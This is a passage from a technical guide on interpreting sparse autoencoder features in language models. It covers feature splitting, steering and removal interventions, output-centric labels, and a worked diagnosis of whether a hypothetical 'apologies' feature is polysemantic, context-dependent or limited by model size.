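To test whether features are atomic, researchers trained a small autoencoder on a dictionary's directions, a technique that Levinson later turned into a penalty. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Training penalises active features, which encourages such combinations. For example, a dictionary could describe three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. With nine features, one for each combination, only one has to be active at a time. The wider dictionary then has three features for "blue", each of which responds to blue in only one shape. The dictionary's width makes these features context-dependent, even if the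 subject model represents colour and shape separately.

However, a feature can divide into parts without being polysemantic. A feature that is active only on Einstein has a clear label, even if it divides into "scientist" and "Germany", which are parts of what one might know about him. Levinson makes a similar concession. A feature for biscuits and browser files also divides into parts, but those parts have no subject in common. The small autoencoder can find the parts in both cases, and whether they belong together depends only on the level of generality the researcher has chosen.

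Song and colleagues object to the pessimism about uniqueness because most features can recur across training runs if the design is right. The two positions are compatible, since two dictionaries of the same width may agree closely while a wider one divides the same activations differently. Song and colleagues also regard recurrence as a precondition for a canonical set, not proof of one. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical features exist, and recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

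A missing label for "obligation" at one width is therefore weak evidence about the subject model. If a wider dictionary has separate features for duties and dates, the subject model already represented them separately. If a single feature still covers both at every width and with different numbers of active features, the subject model may store them in almost the same direction, as the toy networks did with concepts that always occurred together when the networks lacked capacity. That result would make a shortage of capacity a more plausible explanation, but testing it would still require a larger subject model.

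## Evidence from interventions

Two features can be active on exactly the same tokens but affect the model's output differently. Suppose both are active only on duties in contracts. One makes "shall" more likely as the next word, while the later layers don't use the other. A researcher who only reads the activating passages would give both the same label. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues distinguish information that a model encodes from information that it uses. An activation record is evidence only of encoding. To test whether the model uses a feature, a researcher has to change the feature while the model runs and measure the effect on the output.

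### Removing a feature and adding to it

To intervene on a dictionary feature, a researcher replaces its value fᵢ(x) with a chosen value α. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) do this in three steps.

1. Run the sparse autoencoder on the activations x and record the error of its reconstruction.
2. Set the feature to α and rebuild the activations from the altered list of features.
3. Add the error back and run the remaining layers on the result.

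Because the error goes back in, nothing else changes, and the whole edit comes down to

x′ = x + (α − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

Setting α to 0 removes the feature's contribution, and setting it to a large value increases the contribution, which researchers call steering. Removal has no effect where the feature is inactive, because fᵢ(x) is already zero there. Steering works on any text, so it can test a feature in contexts where it never activates on its own.

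For a feature that is active on duties in contracts, the possible causes of an unclear label predict different results.

| Feature | Removal where it is active | Steering in a casual chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed: duties and dates | Duty words become less likely in some passages, dates in others | Both duties and dates appear |
| Blend of duty and formal register | Duties and formal wording both weaken | The chat becomes formal as well as full of duties |
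| Duty, switched on by register | Duty words become less likely | Duties appear in casual wording ("you gotta") |

Steering could therefore distinguish the joint feature in the three-concept dictionary from a duty feature that activates only in certain registers. If each were steered during a chat, only the joint feature would make the wording more formal.

With steering, however, the sign of a mixture may be one effect with two unrelated parts, because the edit always moves x along the same direction dᵢ. If that direction combines duties and dates, steering pushes towards both in every context. Removal is more likely to show the parts separately, because a weaker signal for dates matters little in a sentence that has no place for a date.

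Neither intervention can show whether model size is the cause, since a mixture that exists because the model is small has the same effects as any other mixture.

### How hard to push

Strong steering can take the model outside its normal operating range. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, controlled for this with the KL divergence between steered and unsteered next-token predictions, which is zero when the two are identical. They adjusted the steering strength α until the divergence reached 0.25 or 0.5. Tests at 0.5 and 1 on 800 features gave similar overall results but more degenerate text. At a divergence of 1, a feature labelled as being about purchasing made the model write "purchase" over and over. Such output shows which word the direction favours most, but it could easily hide a second meaning.

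Jørgensen and Hansen choose the steering strength separately for each feature, from 20 values of α. GPT-4o rates the steered texts on fluency, on whether they follow the instruction and on whether they include the concept in the label, and the researchers use the strength with the best combined rating. They argue that successful steering would confirm a feature's true label, and that steering avoids the illusion Bolukbasi and colleagues found because it does not depend on the corpus that supplied the passages.

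Successful steering doesn't establish that a feature has a single meaning. The rating depends on whether the concept is present, so a feature for both duties and dates could pass as a duty feature. Steering also doesn't show when the feature is active, which is half of what a label is meant to describe. Jørgensen and Hansen had already discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, so their success rate doesn't apply to features in general.

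A failure to steer is just as hard to interpret. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025, *SAEs Are Good for Steering*) give each feature two scores, both based on the tokens that its direction most promotes. The input score is high if the feature is also active on those tokens, and the output score is high if steering makes the model generate them. Features with high output scores steered the model well, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. A feature that hardly moves the output towards a concept can therefore still have a clear label for its input.

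Feature splitting may also weaken the effect of steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features whose activity best matches a behaviour are not the best set for steering it, and proposes including split features. If a wide dictionary has divided "duty" among five features, steering with one of them may have little effect, even though each has a single meaning.

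### A test of GPT-4's labels

In 2023, Huang and colleagues used interventions to check the labels that Bills and colleagues had generated with GPT-4 for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They first tested the labels on ordinary text, where average precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50 for 300 neurons whose labels had explanation scores of at least 0.8.

One of the errors shows how a wrong label can make a neuron seem to have an unrelated second meaning and an unexplained dependence on context. A neuron labeled "days of the week" was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it was inactive on some days that did not follow "on". The label "names after 'on'" might account for most of this behavior.

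For the interventions, Huang and colleagues chose six concepts that together account for about 27% of the labels, and wrote two tasks for each. GPT-2 XL could already complete all the prompts correctly.

| Concept in the label | Tasks | Example, with the expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Converting units, comparing numbers | "The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles (": 3.2 |
| Verbs | Past tense, transitive or intransitive use | "They play piano every day, so I believe last night they also": played |
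| Locations | Capital of a country, city of a landmark | "The capital of Canada is": Ottawa |
| Names of people | Choice of pronoun, state that a governor governed | "Alice didn't come because": she |
| Time expressions | Tense, the following day | "Yesterday was Wednesday", then "Today is": Thursday |
| Plural endings | Agreement of verbs, agreement of pronouns | "We saw the trees, which": were |

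The researchers swapped neurons' values between two prompts instead of removing the neurons. For example, they could run the model on a prompt about Canada but give the chosen neurons their values from a prompt about France. If those neurons carry the location, the answer should change from Ottawa to Paris. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of 256 such pairs in which the answer changes as expected.

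Huang and colleagues then selected between 1% and 100% of the neurons in one or more layers in three ways: at random, by how confidently GPT-4 had given them the label, and by how strongly their activity correlated with the concept's tokens in the test prompts. On most tasks, selecting by GPT-4's confidence worked about as well as selecting at random. It worked better for numbers, but still far worse than selecting by correlation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the effect.

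The correlation method had an advantage because it had access to the test prompts. The swap test is also harder to pass than a label such as "locations" implies. A neuron that takes the same value for every country indicates that a place is under discussion, but not which one. Swapping Canada's value for France's would change nothing, so the neuron would fail the test even though its label was correct.

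The result is still good evidence that a confident label from activating passages is a poor guide to a neuron's effects. It is weaker evidence about whether any particular neuron is mixed, because Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer. With the correlation method, the groups that did change it had hundreds of neurons.

### Labels for what a feature makes the model say

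If a feature's effect matters as much as its activity, the label could describe the effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues generate such output-centric labels in two ways. The first, which takes less compute, multiplies the feature's direction by the table that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token. The explainer then gets the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The second steers the feature on 32 random passages, averages the change in each token's score, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most.

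The researchers tested each label against both the inputs that activate the feature and the feature's effect on output. For the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. For the output test, the subject model completed openings such as "I think" while the researchers steered the feature, and then again with each of two random features. A judge read the label and chose which of the three sets of texts matched it, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

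In Gemma 2, labels from activating passages passed the output test for 49% of dictionary features, compared with 57% for labels from the feature's direction. In GPT-2 Small, the two kinds of label did about equally well on the output test (44% and 43%), but labels from activating passages did better on the input test, at 44% against 24%. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence raised the GPT-2 Small figures to 60% on the input test and 47% on the output test.

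A feature with one function can have input and output labels that disagree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active on sentences about business and competition and promotes words about war. It helps the model write "trade war" or "bidding war", although the labels "business competition" and "war" look unrelated. Similarly, a feature that is active on "the tenant" and promotes "shall" could get the input label "parties to a contract" and the output label "obligation".

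To see how common this is, the researchers compared the two labels for 100 dictionary features in Gemma 2, using only labels that had passed both tests.

| Relation between the labels | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| They describe different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| The output label is a more general version of the input label | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

Only the last group gives a reason to suspect polysemanticity, and not a strong one, because a reader who had never heard of a trade war might have put the war feature there. Comparing labels of the same kind is sounder. Two unrelated input labels, each with its own unrelated effect on the output, suggest a mixture much more strongly than an input label that differs from an output label.

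Output labels can also help when there are no activating passages to read. In some of Gemma 2's dictionaries, up to 29% of the features never activated on the text used for their Neuronpedia pages. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new prompts for a sample of these features, based on the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of the sampled features from dictionaries trained on the activations passed between layers, and 9% of those from dictionaries trained on the output of MLP blocks. But in 73% of the successful cases, a single token after the beginning-of-text marker was enough, and activity on such an unnatural prompt is weak evidence of how a feature behaves in ordinary writing.

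### One feature's effects across many contexts

A context-dependent feature should have related effects wherever it is active, assuming the rest of the model processes its signal in much the same way each time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used a method called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis to test how consistent these effects are.

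For one feature, they take up to 64 contexts in which it is active. In each context c they run the rest of Gemma 2 2B twice, once from the dictionary's full reconstruction and once from the reconstruction without the feature. The effect is the difference in the scores of all possible next tokens:

Δ_c = scores without the feature − scores with it

They then average the cosine over all pairs of contexts:

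consistency = average of cos(Δ_c, Δ_c′)

A value of at least 0.8 counts as one consistent direction. Below that, the method checks for opposite directions along one line, several separate directions, and effects confined to a few dimensions.

Suppose a feature has one effect in 32 contexts and a perpendicular effect in the other 32. Pairs from the same group have a cosine of 1 and the rest have 0, so the consistency is 0.49, and the method should find two separate directions. If the split is 58 to 6, however, the consistency is 0.83, and the method would treat the feature as having one effect, missing a second meaning that accounts for about a tenth of the contexts.

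Hoang and colleagues compared two groups of features from layer 12, using three dictionaries of about 65,000 features each. The first group came from questions about which country a city is in. The researchers expected these features to be "value-like", meaning they stand for fixed information such as "France". The second group came from tasks in which the answer depends on the prompt: copying a word from a random sequence, matching trigger words to arbitrary labels, applying rules about invented words, and translating. They call these features "pointer-like", because the same operation applies to a different word each time. The table adds up the results for the three dictionaries. It includes only features with enough contexts to analyse, and counts a pointer-like feature once for each task for which it was selected.

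| Pattern of effects | Value-like | Pointer-like |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 25 | 3 |
| Opposite directions along one line | 14 | 0 |
| Several separate directions | 12 | 0 |
| A few dimensions | 2,032 | 3 |
| Spread over many dimensions | 2,589 | 74 |
| No pattern identified | 5,960 | 159 |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

Only about one value-like feature in 400 had a single consistent effect. If varying effects proved polysemanticity, nearly every feature here would be polysemantic.

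The pointer-like features show why that inference fails. Removing all nine that one dictionary had for the trigger-word task cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average, so the pointer-like features contribute to the task. But a feature that helps to copy whatever word came before must promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in the next, so its effects on the output have nothing in common even though its function stays the same.

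Removing a feature always subtracts a multiple of the same direction dᵢ, but the effect on the output can vary between prompts because attention in later layers combines the result with information from the rest of the prompt. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a "France" feature could raise the score of "Japan" in one sentence and of "Spanish" in another. A mixed feature should produce effects in several separate directions, but they warn that this pattern may only reflect different tasks, prompt templates or token positions.

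The numbers probably overstate how erratic features are. The cosine includes changes to every token in the vocabulary, so two removals could both make "must" less likely and still get a low score because thousands of irrelevant tokens changed differently. The selection of value-like features was also loose. In one dictionary it picked 12,900 features, a fifth of the total, which is too many for all of them to represent countries. For more than half of the features in each group, the method found no pattern, but this does not show that their effects are scattered.

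A useful test of the obligation feature is to remove it in sentences that differ only in content and compare the effects on the relevant tokens. If removal makes "must" and "shall" less likely in a lease, a loan agreement and a set of club rules, the effects are related even if the full lists of scores differ. If removal also makes month names less likely in sentences that only record a date, it becomes more plausible that the feature mixes unrelated functions, unless a single operation, such as copying a term from earlier in the document, explains both effects.

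Hoang and colleagues leave open whether effects are as scattered in larger models. If later layers in a larger model use each signal in more ways, the larger model's features will have more varied effects. They may then look more mixed than a small model's, even if each feature still has a single function.

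## Diagnosing one feature step by step

Suppose a researcher expects one dictionary feature of a small language model to mean "apologies". Three runs of the explainer return "expressions of regret", "customer service messages" and "polite notices". The feature is invented, and so are its activation rates below, but a researcher could run all of the tests with current tools. The four candidate causes make these predictions:

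| Test | Feature is mixed | Feature depends on context | Small model is the reason | Labelling is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated labelling | Labels name apologies and something unrelated | Labels agree on apologies and may omit the context | As for a mixed feature | Better passages or a stronger explainer lead to one label |
| Content by register | Apologies and another content are active in both registers | Apologies are active in one register only | As for a mixed feature | One content is active in both registers |
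| Removal | Two unrelated kinds of wording weaken | Apologies weaken where the feature is active | As for a mixed feature | One kind of wording weakens |
| Wider dictionary | Separates if the narrow dictionary caused the mixture | Dependence stays, or another feature fills the gap | Stays mixed | Still one meaning |
| Matched larger models | Separates only if size is the reason | Dependence may stay or grow | Separates above some size | Still one meaning |

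The columns for a mixed feature and a small model match on the first three tests because a model's small size is one possible cause of mixed features. Measurements on the small model alone can't establish that size is the cause, though results from a wider dictionary can be evidence against it.

### Case A: active in letters but not in chats

The feature is active on 62% of apologies in formal letters, on 8% of those in chats, and on almost nothing else. Treat it as a detector of apologies. Recall is then the share of apologies that activate it, and precision is the share of its activations that fall on apologies. (The two terms swap places when one scores the label as a classifier, as EleutherAI does.) If a share p of the apologies in a test set are formal,

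recall = 0.62p + 0.08(1 − p)

| Formal share of the apologies | Recall |
|---|---|
| 90% | 57% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 10% | 13% |

The model is the same in all three rows, but someone who tested a small model on letters and a large one on chats could mistake this drop for an effect of size. Precision stays near 100% in every row, so reading the activating passages doesn't expose the problem, and ten runs of the explainer might all return "apologies".

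The gap between 62% and 8% doesn't yet prove that register matters, because letters and chats also differ in topic. Companies write letters about late orders and wrong bills, while friends apologise in chats for missing a call. Suppose the feature responds mainly to apologies about orders and bills, whatever the register:

| | Letters | Chats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of apologies about orders and bills | 88% | 5% |
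| Active on apologies about orders and bills | 70% | 70% |
| Active on private apologies | 5% | 5% |
| Active on all apologies | 62% | 8% |

The totals match case A, although register has no effect. To tell the two explanations apart, the researcher writes about each topic in both registers. If register is responsible, the feature should activate on roughly 62% of formal letters about a forgotten birthday and roughly 8% of chats about a wrong bill. If topic is responsible, the rates should be roughly 5% and 70%.

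Vocabulary is another possible explanation, since letters tend to have "apologise" where chats have "sorry". EleutherAI tests whether a feature depends on context by placing a token that activates it among 19 random tokens. If "apologise" activates the feature as often among random tokens as in a letter, the feature probably responds to the word itself. Random tokens are unlike natural text, so the researcher should also try "sorry" in letters and "apologise" in chats.

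Some of the drop may come from rewording alone. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested features of Gemma 3 27B on 300 sentences and on rewordings that native speakers had checked for meaning. Features with labels about content missed 7% to 15% of the English rewordings, depending on the layer, and 21% to 30% of the Serbian translations. Nothing in their labels indicated this difference. Karne had selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, so features not selected this way may miss more.

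To get the same baseline for the apology feature, the researcher could take 100 formal apologies that activate it and rewrite each one twice, once as another formal apology and once as a chat message. If 90 of the formal versions and 12 of the chat versions activate the feature, rewording accounts for about 10 of the 88 chat versions that don't, and the change in register probably explains most of the rest.

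The formal versions also help to explain the 38% of formal apologies that leave the feature inactive. If 90 of 100 close rewordings activate it, the feature is reliable on one kind of formal apology, and the inactive cases are probably of another kind, perhaps apologies between colleagues or ones that a more specific feature covers. If only 60 activate it, the feature is unreliable even on near copies, and a more precise label won't help much.

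Explanation scores for letters and chats would be weaker evidence than activation rates, because Van der Ben and colleagues found unstable scores even between two general web corpora. A researcher who uses scores should therefore compare two samples of letters before comparing letters with chats.

### Case B: active on apologies and error messages

Now suppose the feature is active on 59% of apologies and 56% of software error messages, in both formal and casual wording. With equal numbers of each, its precision as a detector of apologies is 59/(59 + 56), or about 51%. Precision rises to 91% with ten apologies for every error message and falls to 10% with ten error messages for every apology, while recall stays at 59%.

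Many error messages contain an apology ("Sorry, something went wrong"), so the researcher should first remove those messages. If the feature is inactive on messages like "File not found" and "Oops, that didn't load", it may simply represent apologies. In case B, it remains active on 56% of the messages without an apology.

A small sample is enough to confirm this second response. If the feature is active on 2% of neutral passages, the chance of seeing five or more activations in 30 such passages is about 0.03%, whereas the feature should activate on about 17 of 30 error messages. Estimating the difference between the rates for apologies and error messages to within 10 percentage points would take about 190 passages of each kind, but the researcher doesn't need to show that the rates are equal. The passages should come from different sources, because 30 variations on one template provide much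 less evidence than 30 independent messages.

Finding the second response is harder. Suppose the corpus has 20 apologies for every error message. A random sample of 40 activating passages then has about a 14% chance of containing no error messages. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a more extreme case, a feature that responds to Socrates and to Los Angeles but is active on only about 0.01% of tokens. A random test sample may include neither, in which case it can't be used to test any label for the feature. It is better to draw passages from the record of activations and group them by content before labelling them.

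Once the error messages have turned up, the researcher may be tempted to rescue the expected meaning with a broader label, such as "something has gone wrong". That label could be right, but it must also predict activity on content that didn't inspire it. The researcher could test 100 passages of each of these kinds:

| Content | Active passages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Apologies | 59 |
| Error messages | 56 |
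| Complaints | 3 |
| Accident reports | 2 |
| Product recalls | 4 |

The broad label covers all 500 passages, but only 25% of them activate the feature. The two-part label, "Apologies, or software error messages", covers 200 passages, and 58% of them activate it. A score based only on activating passages would rank the broad label higher, because it covers all 124 of them and the two-part label covers 115. Oikarinen and colleagues found this bias towards generic labels in several common scores.

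Labels in current use can fail the same kind of test. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose Neuronpedia label is about web development instructions. Texts generated from that label didn't activate the feature at all, because it responds to a narrower subject, the programming language Dart. EleutherAI also found that many labels did not lead a language model to write text that activated the feature, and suggested missing context as one reason.

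The feature may still have a single meaning if that meaning is its effect on the output. For example, apologies and error messages often continue with "inconvenience" or "please try again". If removing the feature makes the same few words less likely in both, a label for that effect may be correct. The researcher can test the label by checking whether the feature is also active before "inconvenience" in unrelated text, such as a remark about living far from a station. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged that about 15% of the features they examined were better described by their effect on the output, so this possibility is worth checking.

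### Case C: the mixture disappears in larger models

In case C, the small model's feature has the same activation rates as in case B, and a wider dictionary doesn't separate the two meanings. The researcher then runs the same passages through four larger models in the same family and finds the matching feature in each.

| Parameters | Active on apologies | Active on error messages |
|---|---|---|
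| 0.3 billion | 59% | 56% |
| 1 billion | 61% | 52% |
| 4 billion | 60% | 17% |
| 12 billion | 63% | 3% |
| 27 billion | 62% | 2% |

The response to error messages mostly disappears as model size increases from 1 to 12 billion parameters. If training, depth and dictionaries are comparable, limited size is a reasonable explanation for the mixture.

The small model's feature is still polysemantic. A program that used it to find apologies in an equal mix of apologies and error messages would be wrong about half the time it flagged a text, even if the corresponding feature in a larger model is clean. The diagnosis is therefore "polysemantic, probably because the model is small", and the label should mention both apologies and error messages.

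One larger model would not have been enough. If the researcher had tested only the 1-billion model, they would have seen almost no change and might have rejected the size explanation. The change in the 27-billion model was large, but on its own it could have come from some peculiarity of that model or its dictionary. If size had no effect and every order of the five rates were equally likely, any one larger model would have a lower rate for error messages than the smallest model half the time, but the rate would fall at all four steps only once in 120 times.

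The researcher should match features by content, searching every model, including the small one, for the feature that best separates apologies from neutral passages. The neutral passages should contain no error messages. If the small model has another feature that is active on apologies but not on error messages, it already separates the two, and lack of capacity is a poor explanation.

The larger models should also have a feature that is active on error messages. If none does, their dictionaries may have missed this content rather than separated it. A missing match for apologies isn't evidence of separation either, since Dravid and colleagues found counterparts for a smaller share of neurons as models grew.

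Retraining the small model from different random weights would test the explanation further. If one of the new small models separates apologies from error messages, small size may make the mixture more likely but doesn't make it unavoidable.

### The order of the tests

Before testing, the researcher should write down how broad a meaning can be and still count as one, the candidate descriptions of the feature, and what result would count against each. The researcher can then start with the tests that take the least work and move on to those that take more.

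1. Repeat the labelling with passages from the whole activation range. At the prices EleutherAI gave in July 2024, one label from Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about a third of a cent, so ten cost about 3 cents. If better passages lead to one consistent label, faulty labelling becomes the main suspect. If the labels name two unrelated contents, the feature may be mixed. Agreement on "apologies" doesn't rule out case A.

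2. Write apologies, the suspected second content and neutral content in both registers, with the same topics in each. This takes a few hundred short passages, and most of the cost is in writing and checking them. If apologies lose much more activity in chats than they do through formal rewording, the diagnosis changes to context dependence. If unrelated content activates the feature in both registers, it changes to polysemanticity. If apologies activate it reliably in both registers and nothing else does, the expected label was right and the explainer was at fault.

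3. Remove the feature and compare the model's predictions. This requires two runs of the model for each passage but no new training. A shared effect on apologies and error messages would be a reason to reconsider a diagnosis of polysemanticity. If removal has no effect in one of them, the feature may respond to that content without the later layers using the signal.

4. Try a wider dictionary. If it has separate features for apologies and error messages, the narrow dictionary caused at least part of the mixture, and there is little reason to blame the subject model's size. If its apology feature misses some apologies, this isn't proof of context dependence, because Tian and colleagues found that features in wider dictionaries miss more of the text they should respond to.

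5. Compare several larger models. This step is for features that are still mixed after the fourth. If the mixture disappears as size increases, the researcher can add size as the probable reason. If it remains at every size tested, the evidence counts against the size explanation up to the largest of those models.

The last two steps take much less work when trained dictionaries are already available. *Beyond a Bag of Features* uses public ones for five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with widths of about 16,000 and 262,000. It also uses dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, with widths of about 32,000 and 128,000. The Gemma dictionaries come in three levels of sparsity, but the middle level covers only some layers, so either of the other two is more convenient for comparing models at similar depths. Without public dictionaries, the fourth step may take far more work than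 the first three together.

A language model can write the test passages, but the researcher should show it passages that activate the feature and leave out the label. In early experiments by Tian and colleagues, adding automatically generated labels to the instructions made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general. Their test used ten new passages per feature, which is enough for averages across features but too few to diagnose a single one. If six of the ten activate the feature, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 26% to 88%.

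An automatic agent can do part of this work. *SAGE* (2025) proposes one that tests and refines several explanations of a feature instead of making a single guess. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, more than ten times as much as ten simple labels at 2024 prices. In several runs it found the correct explanation and then replaced it with a worse one. A researcher who uses such an agent should keep every explanation it proposes and test them all on passages the agent hasn't seen.

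### When to stop at "undetermined"

The researcher should stop when the remaining possible causes would all produce the same result in every test that can still be run. For example, if the feature is active on apologies and error messages, stays mixed in a wider dictionary, and comes from a model with no larger versions, the researcher can't distinguish case B from case C with the available evidence. The conclusion is then "polysemantic, reason undetermined", and the two-part label is still justified.

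A test can also be inconclusive because the sample is too small. Suppose the feature activates on 7 of 12 apologies in letters and 4 of 12 in chats. The difference is 25 percentage points, but its approximate 95% interval runs from −14 to 64, so register may have no effect or a very large one. Testing more passages, up to a maximum the researcher set beforehand, would help narrow the interval. If the interval at that maximum still includes both no effect and an effect large enough to matter, the influence of register is undetermined. Checking after every few passages and stopping at the first favourable result would make a false positive more likely.

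Label revisions also need a limit. A label might go from "apologies" to "formal apologies", then to "formal apologies from companies", then to "formal apologies from companies about late deliveries". Each version may fit the passages that prompted it, but it has to be tested on new passages to find out whether it predicts anything. If two or three revisions in a row fail that test, it is better to record the label as "undetermined" than to qualify it again.

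How far to go also depends on how much the feature contributes to the model's activations. Zhang and Wang measure this by its dominance, which is its activation divided by the total activation of all features on the same input:

ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σ |fⱼ(x)|

Across the dictionaries examined, the ten most frequently active features together accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some dictionaries for more than 30%. A wrong label for one of these features would lead researchers to misinterpret many inputs, which can justify the cost of larger models. For a rare feature with low dominance, it may be reasonable to stop after the second or third test, unless the researcher needs that particular feature, for example to monitor apologies.

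An undetermined result is still useful if the researcher records which causes the tests excluded, along with the corpus, the number of passages and how they were chosen, the number of random draws, the explainer and the level of generality. Someone who later obtains a wider dictionary or a larger model from the same family can then start at the fourth or fifth test.
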